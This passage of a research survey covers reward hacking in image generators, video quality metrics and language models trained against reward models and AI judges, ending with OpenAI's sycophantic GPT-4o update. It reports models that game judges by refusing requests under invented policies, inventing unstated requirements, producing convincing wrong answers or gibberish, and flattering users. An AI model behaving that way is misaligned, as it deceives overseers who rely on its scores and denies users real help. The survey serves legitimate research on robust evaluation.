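Hong and colleagues describe the artifacts as a loophole that the generator exploits, but the results better fit the explanation that the three critics they trained on overlook artifacts rather than reward them. The object detector and ORM usually gave the flawed image the same score as the other image in the pair, and HPS chose between them at about chance. Training on such critics would not correct distortions that arise as a side effect, but it would give the generator little reason to add them. MANIQA, an image quality metric, more often scored the flawed image higher, so training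 on it might encourage artifacts.

ArtifactReward is a vision-language model prompted to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Software repeatedly rewrote the prompt to reduce errors on about 200 labelled images, so the 80% figure may not carry over to other kinds of artifact. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism score for the smaller Janus-Pro model from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

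HPS training itself had mixed effects on realism, as scored by the same judge. It raised the smaller model's score from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47, so a critic that still helps a weak generator can evidently harm a stronger one.

Combining critics helps when their biases differ. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which studies generators that fill in missing parts of images, reports that PickScore, unlike HPSv2, favours dim lighting, plain compositions and muted colours. Averaging the choices of several reward models made the generator more resistant to exploitation. But averaging cannot remove a weakness that all the critics share. In *E-GRPO* (2026), adding CLIP to HPS counteracted over-saturation, but the generator still produced human faces for prompts such as one describing a jellyfish sleeping in a space station.

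### Collapse while the score rises

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned the open generator FLUX.1-dev to the reward model HPSv2. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images collapsed into severe over-saturation. With UnifiedReward, another reward model, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style.

Wang and colleagues trace both failures to the division by the standard deviation in the GRPO formula. Reward models often give almost the same score to images made from the same prompt. Suppose half the images in a group score 0.300 and the other half 0.302. The standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are $-1$ and $+1$, the same as for scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The gap may come only from the reward model's slight bias towards vivid colours, but it affects training as much as a large difference in quality would. Wang and colleagues call this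 an illusory advantage. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, which fits the earlier collapse with HPSv2.

Their remedy uses a model that compares two images at a time and rewards each image by the share of the other images in its group that it beats. Since this model might be a better critic, they also ran a control that ranked the images by their UnifiedReward scores and used the resulting win rates as rewards. The control greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, so the form of the reward matters even when the critic stays the same.

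But the control doesn't confirm that small gaps were the cause. Ranking eight images without ties always gives win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores are, so tiny gaps still count fully. Ranking does limit the influence of outliers, which could explain the improvement at least as well. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight falls from about 2.65 to 1.53, so an image with an exceptionally high score, perhaps caused by a flaw in the critic, has less effect on training.

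Wang and colleagues' results also show how easily other learned metrics can fail to detect the damage. None of the measures in this table was used in training on HPSv2.

| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | UniGenBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.30 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.77 |
| Trained on pairwise comparisons | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 69.46 |

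All three learned quality metrics rose after training on HPSv2, even though the images tended to be over-saturated. But the score fell on UniGenBench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro answers specific questions about each image. The score for following the requested style dropped from 83.9 to 75.2. Five annotators checked 400 such questions, and Gemini agreed with their majority 83% of the time. Specific questions about each image were thus a better check here than another general quality score.

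### A reward model trained on five million votes

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used an unusually large amount of human data from Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where users compare images without knowing which models made them. The researchers trained a reward model on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators, then used it to tune FLUX.2-dev.

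With this reward alone, the score kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the tuned generator's best checkpoint beat the original 50.7% of the time, which is no clear improvement. The generator increasingly left out things the prompt requested, though its images remained at least as attractive. A second generator, Ideogram 4, won only 26.6% of comparisons when tuned the same way.

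Training the critic on more votes still helped when it was part of a broader set of rewards. Ban and colleagues added checklists covering whether everything in the prompt is present and, when the prompt calls for it, whether the image is free of unrequested additions. With these checklists, the win rate rose from 53.7% for a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes to 64.2% for one trained on the full set.

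They also tried to make the reward model less sensitive to low-level details. During training, they randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted its hue slightly, and added noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 brightness steps. This should reduce the effect of some fragile patterns on the model, but random noise is a much milder test than the worst-case changes used in adversarial training. The effect of this step is unknown because it was not among the four design choices they tested separately.

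### Detectors used as vetoes

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of their best generator and found that it repeatedly added unrequested garbled text and made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. A vision-language model can check for garbled text in a single image. Excessive realism is harder to judge from one image, so the detector compares the image with one that the frozen original generator made from the same prompt. It makes the comparison in both orders because a judge may favour whichever image comes first.

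A detector can only veto a reward. Let $z$ be an image's preference score relative to the average, and let $v$ be 1 if an applicable detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. Training uses

$$\bar z = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0)$$

A flawed image with a score of 1.5 therefore gets 0, while one with a score of $-0.5$ keeps it. An image without the flaw gets no bonus. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' results as another reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore in place of their own reward model, the win rate was 41.9% for the added reward and 57.1% for the veto.

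The veto still leaves some incentive to fool a detector. An image that people like keeps its positive score if the detector misses a hidden flaw in it. The detectors also cover only habits that someone has already found. Some detectors would do harm if applied to every prompt, since realism is a fault only when the prompt calls for something else, so a language model selects in advance which detectors apply to each prompt.

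Training with the detectors did not by itself improve the overall win rate. The generator trained with them won 63.5% of comparisons, and the one trained without them won 64.2%. But the two generators failed on largely different prompts, and averaging their weights produced a generator that won 66.0%.

The best evidence comes from Arena's leaderboard, where users voted without knowing which model made each image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,132.8 points to 1,190.3 after training without detectors, and the averaged generator reached 1,202.1. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. About 58 of those points came before the detectors were added, and the remaining 12 are within the margin of error, which is 13 points for the final score alone. The votes support the recipe as a whole much more strongly than they support the detectors' vetoes.

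The leaderboard votes come from the same website as the votes that trained the critic. They would show if the images became less appealing to Arena's users, but a recurring visual feature that pleases people at first glance could raise both the critic's score and the leaderboard rating.

### Preprocessing that raises VMAF

Quality metrics face similar pressure when engineers use them to compare video compression methods. VMAF, which Netflix developed with the University of Southern California, combines several measurements of a video frame with a formula fitted to viewers' ratings. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) applied two ordinary image filters to four videos before compression. Adjusting the contrast raised one video's score from 68 to 74. Mild sharpening also raised the score of a frame from that video, although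 the frame looked almost the same to the researchers. They did not test this with viewers.

*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova et al., 2021) extended the search to 618 videos and many more filters. A genetic algorithm adjusted each filter's settings to maximize VMAF. The most effective filter, which increases contrast separately in each part of a frame, raised the score by a median of 50.2% and at most 218.8%. An exact copy of the original scores about 100, so the video with the largest increase scored around 319. In most cases where the score rose by more than 50 points, the picture looked worse.

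For six of the videos, 114 viewers compared the original with filtered versions whose VMAF scores were 46% higher on average. They chose the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons. Siniukov and colleagues conclude that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but a preference vote cannot establish that, because viewers may see a difference and disagree about which version they prefer. One filter, which changes the range of brightness, ranked highest overall, so some people found the altered picture more attractive.

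Netflix had already released VMAF NEG, a version designed not to reward such enhancement. Adjusting brightness and sharpening the picture together still raised its score by up to 23.6%. The gain averaged 5.93% and exceeded 5% in 15 of 22 videos. The viewers had ranked the same combination of filters last when it was tuned for ordinary VMAF. NEG is harder to exploit, but a slightly higher NEG score is still weak evidence that one compression method is better than another.

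These studies used filters that anyone can apply, but a stronger attack trains a network to process images so that a metric scores them higher after JPEG compression. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) did this in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* with a network of only 32,707 weights. They had 531 people compare the results with ordinary compressed images. The learned metric LPIPS rated the processed image higher in 90.0% of pairs, but people chose it in only 32.2%. For DISTS, another learned metric, the figures were 73.8% and 22.4%.

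SSIM and PSNR, two older measures that use fixed formulas instead of learned ones, best exposed the processing. Their scores tended to fall when the target metric's score rose. They follow human ratings less closely overall than learned metrics do, so they are more useful as a check for exploitation than as a replacement for them.

### The present state of robustness

Newer critics remain vulnerable. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), exploitation became apparent around step 1,020 of training with each of two reward models, which had different underlying networks but learned from the same human preferences. Wang, Pang and colleagues found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) that small pixel changes can inflate the scores AI judges give images. The changes worked on judges that answer one yes-or-no question, judges that combine many such questions, and judges that write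 out a rating.

Their strongest attack pushes a judge towards answering "yes" to simple questions about an image. ArtifactReward and Ban and colleagues' detector for garbled text also rely on yes-or-no answers from vision-language models, so similar attacks might work on them. However, such attacks would need to follow the judge's gradient, which reinforcement learning does not do.

*VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on video classifiers, still lists VMAF among its measures of how much an attack distorts a video. This is risky because ordinary filters can raise the VMAF score while the picture looks the same or worse.

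Some researchers now design metrics specifically to be robust. *BiRQA* (2026) is one such image quality metric, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that robust training can also improve CLIP-based metrics. Others limit how long or how freely the generator trains. *DiT-Air* (2025) stops training early because HPSv2 sometimes gives poor images very high scores. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, a KL penalty and limits on each update delayed the unwanted changes, which by step 780 included a drift towards animation. These controls limit how far an exploit develops, but the critic still has the weakness.

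### What selection by eye can miss

People can see almost all the failures in these training studies. They include garish colours, extra faces, missing objects, and the horizontal and vertical stripes that *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes. Viewers may not recognize many of these as signs of a problem with the critic, because a single vivid image gives them no reason to suspect it. The change is much easier to identify next to an image from the original generator.

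Reinforcement learning can favour only differences that already occur among the sampled images. Colour, lighting and composition vary widely between samples, so it is more likely to exploit these than a precise pattern spread over 150,000 pixel values, which will hardly ever appear by chance, even if the critic would score it highly. Gradient methods such as DRaFT can find such a pattern directly, and Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to produce adversarial examples.

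The few available comparisons agree with this. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a gradient method called ReFL produced over-detailed images with fine-grained noise. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026), following the gradient through only the last generation step left the content unchanged but added patchy textures and red shadows that raised a CLIP-based score. Reinforcement learning can also favour fine detail when its sampling process introduces that detail. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes work on sampling noise that reward models may score as realistic texture. People could see the problems in these images, but the exploited signals were closer to those in adversarial examples.

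Researchers using these methods would also be unlikely to notice an imperceptible exploit. Hong and colleagues relied on people to decide which images in their test pairs contain artifacts. Ban and colleagues looked for recurring faults in images that had already performed badly. Neither collection would include an image whose score rose without a visible change. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) states that its examples were not chosen to highlight severe exploitation, which avoids one kind of bias, but readers still have to judge the images by eye. The shortage of imperceptible exploits in these studies is therefore weak evidence that such exploits are rare.

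Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin raised the same concern about quality metrics. They suggested training a network to raise several metrics at once while barely changing the image, so that viewers would not notice the manipulation and other metrics would not reveal it.

A direct test would be to apply noise or compression, too weak for viewers to notice, to images from both the tuned and the original generator. If most of the tuned images' advantage in reward score then disappeared, much of the gain must have come from detail that people don't see. The test would miss any invisible signal that survives such changes. Hong, Wang, Ban and their colleagues do not report such a measurement, so it remains unknown how much of the rise in score came from imperceptible signals.

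## Experiments on language models trained against reward models and AI judges

Every word of a text is visible, so theory gives most reason to expect signals that people see but don't recognize, or that appear only in aggregate. Developers can also miss an obvious exploit if nobody reads the outputs. Some text tasks have answers that software can check exactly, which gives researchers a better held-out evaluator than most image experiments have.

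### Overoptimization curves

Tracking overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time, with the gold model as the held-out evaluator. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

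The gold score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point, then

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula describes picking the best of $n$ samples and the second describes reinforcement learning. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the strength of the decline, and each method has its own values. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Picking the best of $n$ gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so if the peak came at the best of 16, the gain would be gone at about the best of 4,200. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its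 peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

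The gold score fell, whereas independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would only have slowed its rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy's errors are not both independent and normally distributed, or that some other effect is at work.

Later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only unintended signal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to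 4 billion, the new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

When the proxy and gold scores diverge, they show that the language model exploited the proxy, but they don't identify the pattern it used, so these results can't be sorted into the three senses of "invisible". The gold model is also a learned critic, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment it had the same architecture as the proxies. Any pattern that both the gold model and the proxy reward counts as quality.

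### Newer judges and the KL penalty

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with current kinds of judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B against the judges.

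Every language model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up overoptimized. Most reached the judge's top score of 9 while their gold scores dropped. Larger judges generally delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the drop.

A KL penalty did not prevent overoptimization either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the largest non-reasoning judge and the Llama model, and saw similar overoptimization at all of them. Gao and colleagues had already found that, at a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They described its effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping". This fits the two-feature model, in which a stronger penalty shrinks the useful and useless gains by the same factor.

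Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings, and Liu and colleagues tested only one pairing of judge and language model. A penalty can still help developers hold the system near the point where the gold score peaks, but they need a held-out evaluator to find that point.

People usually choose a judge by measuring how well it agrees with trusted scores on a fixed set of answers. In this experiment, that agreement was a poor predictor of what happened in training. In the table, 100 would mean perfect agreement with the gold judge.

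| Judge | Agreement | Language models trained against it, by gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimized |
| 14B, no reasoning, with checklists from the gold judge | 89.7 | Overoptimized |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Overoptimized |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Overoptimized |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High to the end |
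| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High to the end |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to overoptimization, while a much smaller one with lower agreement did not seem to. The successful judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Size still mattered, since a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained the same way delayed the decline but didn't stop it. Judges trained on shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning produced language models with lower gold scores on average.

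### The refusal that judges rewarded

The Llama model got its high gold scores by learning to refuse requests, not by giving better answers. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, the model replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then printed a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs and found that the model used this strategy consistently.

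The gold judge already had instructions to treat outputs crafted to win a high score as very poor. In the essay example, gpt-oss-120b still reasoned that the policy was real, found nothing adversarial, and gave a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics. The two Qwen models did not match the Llama model's results.

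Another version of the experiment used a reasoning judge that compares two answers. The Llama model trained with this judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its outputs added requirements the user had never stated and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to mark the other answer down for missing them.

Someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal knows immediately that something is wrong, so this exploit was not invisible to people in any of the three senses. Developers could miss it only by relying on training and benchmark scores without reading the outputs. The researchers who read the outputs here were alert to the problem because they had already seen models try to manipulate judges in preliminary runs, but the failure is hard to overlook in even one output.

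The gold judge was a weak held-out evaluator because the smaller judges had learned to reason as it did, so whatever misled them was likely to mislead it too. GPT-4.1 also failed, although it had no part in the training and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Using a different model and a different format is therefore not always enough to make a check independent. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result does not show how another developer's model would have done.

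### Wrong answers that look right

A wrong number in a tidy solution is harder to spot than a plain refusal. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play, in which one language model writes several answers to a question, judges them without a reference answer, and then trains to prefer those it accepted. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Software compared each final answer with the known solution, a check Zhou calls a hidden anchor, but neither the model nor the judge received the result.

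After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers, up from 72%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%. The possible size of such a gap follows from simple arithmetic. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1 - a)\,f - a\,(1 - t) \leq 1 - a$$

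A judge can wrongly accept only incorrect answers, so a model that is usually right leaves little to exploit. Here the gap could be at most 0.79, and it reached 0.735. Zhou had deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by making it answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason in writing, it got 84% right and the gap was 0.086. The large gap is therefore a warning about tasks near the limit of a model's ability, which no longer include ordinary school mathematics.

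When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval in a control experiment, the judge's overestimate did not grow and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, which ties the effect to the judge. Whether the exploit appears also depends partly on chance. With a different language model, Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five runs. Selection can also produce the exploit without any training. When a judge chose the best of 16 programs for each coding problem, the gap between its approval and the true success rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

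The accepted mistakes were cleanly laid out but arithmetically wrong, and were shorter on average than before training. They are a good example of an unrecognized signal because every number is visible, but a reader has to redo the calculation to find the error. Someone spot-checking by skimming would probably accept many of them. Zhou did not test people, but cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators.

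The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution and reject it when in doubt. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposed answer. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer had biased the judge towards it. A judge that answers independently can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, and this judge solved 93% of the problems by itself.

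The same idea works as a training reward. When Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer and accept only a match, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change removed the exploit without teaching the model more mathematics. The method requires a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse and an 8-billion-parameter judge better. The method also requires answers that software can match exactly, so it does not yet work for essays.

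### Critics that score each step

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only its result, which might make them harder to exploit, because a false step should lower the score even if the rest reads well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

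The two critics failed in different ways. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," a failure any reader would notice. This critic rates a solution by its worst step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim has no wrong step.

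The Skywork result is harder to judge by eye, so Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain depended on wording. They took the trained model's solutions to new problems, used software to rephrase them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the model's score by 0.395, and rephrasing its answers removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork critic's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that training had led the model to use wording that this family of critics scores especially highly. The answers were still almost always wrong, so the remaining 57% of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning.

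The image experiments lacked a test that changes a detail people don't care about and measures how much of the gain disappears. This experiment comes close to a text version of that test. The signal is unrecognized because readers can see the wording but cannot tell which phrases the critic rewards, and they would judge the rephrased solution equally good. The experiment covers one small language model that could solve almost none of the problems, so the 43% is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do.

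Critics can also give high scores to text that no reader would accept. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a search program to find gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 34 to 44 points on average. The same model scored answers by GPT-5 at 17 and random text at $-3$.

### A habit that averages conceal

In some failures, each answer looks normal on its own. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with this judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

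A model that declines to name the capital of a state that no longer exists seems appropriately cautious. The pattern of abstaining shows only when someone groups many answers by subject, and the overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal it. A developer would have to suspect this category or break the results down finely enough to find it.

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to a single question, the model memorized it for that question only. Errors about a whole kind of question spread to new questions, which suggests that a judge's systematic errors are the most likely to spread. Yue and Vance avoided the damage by dropping the judge and rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's own samples agreed on. This earned as much reward as training with the answer key, and the model kept answering questions about former capitals.

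### Ensembles and shared errors

One remedy is to use several critics, so that a pattern that fools one doesn't decide the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization compared with single models. Ensembles generalized better when their members had differed since pretraining than when they differed only in the final training on preferences. But even these ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization, because all their members made similar errors.

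The reason is easy to see if we write the score that critic $j$ gives an answer as

$$r_j = r^\star + c + e_j$$

where $r^\star$ is the true quality, $c$ an error that all the critics share and $e_j$ the error peculiar to critic $j$. If four critics have separate errors of equal size that are independent of one another, averaging halves the typical size of that part. It leaves $c$ unchanged. Disagreement among the critics comes only from $e_j$, so it gives no warning of a shared error, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. A shared error does no harm if it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, since it then doesn't change which answer wins.

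Disagreement between reward models is also a weak signal on ordinary text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared two reward models trained with different random seeds. The correlation between the size of their disagreement and the gold score was $-0.05$ on a language model's normal answers and $-0.70$ on answers found specifically to exploit one of the reward models. Penalizing disagreement may thus catch extreme cases but add noise to the rest.

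Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that passed an answer only if all three accepted it. In the run least favourable to Zhou's argument, the panel passed 44% of the wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards. The average over three runs was 65%. In the least favourable run, the panel passed 581 wrong answers, whereas about 497 would have passed if the judges' errors had been independent. So most of the failure came from individual judges being too lenient, and their shared errors made it somewhat worse. Gemma had accepted 76% of the wrong answers even before training.

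When the panel was used as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GSM8K. Training against an ensemble of evaluators improved accuracy at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

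In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train against one judge and use a panel of three leading models from different developers only for evaluation. This makes the evaluation less dependent on any single judge. But given how far the exploits in the other experiments transferred, the panel's approval is weaker evidence than an exact check or a person reading the answers.

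### Retraining the critic

Developers can also search for a critic's mistakes and train it not to repeat them. Bukharin and colleagues found poor answers that leading reward models scored highly, including some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected answers, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their own search no longer succeeded. Reinforcement learning could then run for three times as many steps without visible overoptimization.

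That delay is useful, but it does not prove that the critic is sound, since a different search might still find a way to exploit it. Bukharin and colleagues note that small failures easily escape human evaluation.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that even leading judges can approve answers with almost no content, and that training new judges on truncated answers made them resistant to this. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point. An AI judge also preferred their answers, though the refusal experiment shows that such a preference is uncertain evidence. The strongest hardening brought no clear further gain and made the reward model less accurate on ordinary comparisons.

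Developers can update a reward model without searching for its failures by collecting new preferences on the language model's latest answers, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using a gold model instead of people to supply the preferences. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

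Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. It avoids the forgetting seen in GAN discriminators, which train only on the generator's current images. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was also safer than continuing from the last version, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The fresh labels help only if the labeler notices the exploit. In this experiment, the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, but a human annotator might approve the same tidy wrong answer again.

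In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update a small part of the reward model at every training step, using the language model's internal activity as extra input. This raised the win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by between 5.2% and 8.0%. The method needs no new human labels because it treats the reward model's highest-scored answer in each group as the better one and the lowest-scored as the worse. If the reward model ranks an exploit first, the update reinforces that mistake.

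*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out which features a reward depends on. The method reconstructs the reward that would explain how training changed a language model, then uses a sparse autoencoder to split that reward into features people can interpret. It ranked a randomly chosen exploiting answer above a randomly chosen normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% using the reward score alone. This could reveal signals that people had not recognized. But the method identifies suspicious features from a small set of answers already known to exploit the reward, so someone has to notice the first examples.

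## Reports from deployed AI systems

Most of the experiments so far used small models and short training runs. Reports from deployed products cover systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and some describe failures that nobody set out to produce. But these reports provide less evidence about causes, because outsiders can prompt a model and read its answers but can't inspect its rewards or retrain it with one reward removed. Companies can do both, but they choose what to publish and seldom report the controlled comparison that would identify the cause.

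### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed review.

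The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Reinforcement learning has to score new answers that no user has rated, so this reward presumably came from a model that predicts users' reactions, although OpenAI doesn't describe it. OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. A thumbs-up, like people's choices between answers used to train a reward model, doesn't record why the user liked the answer.

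OpenAI also believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen without either reward getting worse. Suppose a flattering answer loses $c$ points on the main reward and gains $g$ points on the feedback reward, and the two have weights $w_m$ and $w_u$. Flattery then pays whenever

$$w_u\, g > w_m\, c$$

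With $c = 1$, $g = 1.5$ and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, flattery lowers the total by 0.25. With equal weights of 0.5, it raises the total by 0.25, so training starts to encourage it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not testing specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

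The A/B test was only partly independent of the new training reward. According to OpenAI, such tests measure things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. The new reward used the same kind of thumbs feedback, so a model trained to earn more approval could be expected to do well on that part of the test. The testers' impressions did not depend on that feedback.

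The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight. The right response to testers' unease depends on how often they have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI doesn't say. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 23% chance of being faulty. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound ones, the chance is 64%. Even a 23% chance might justify a closer look at conversations before a release to hundreds of millions of people.

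The problem became clear within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said it will formally treat behaviour and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

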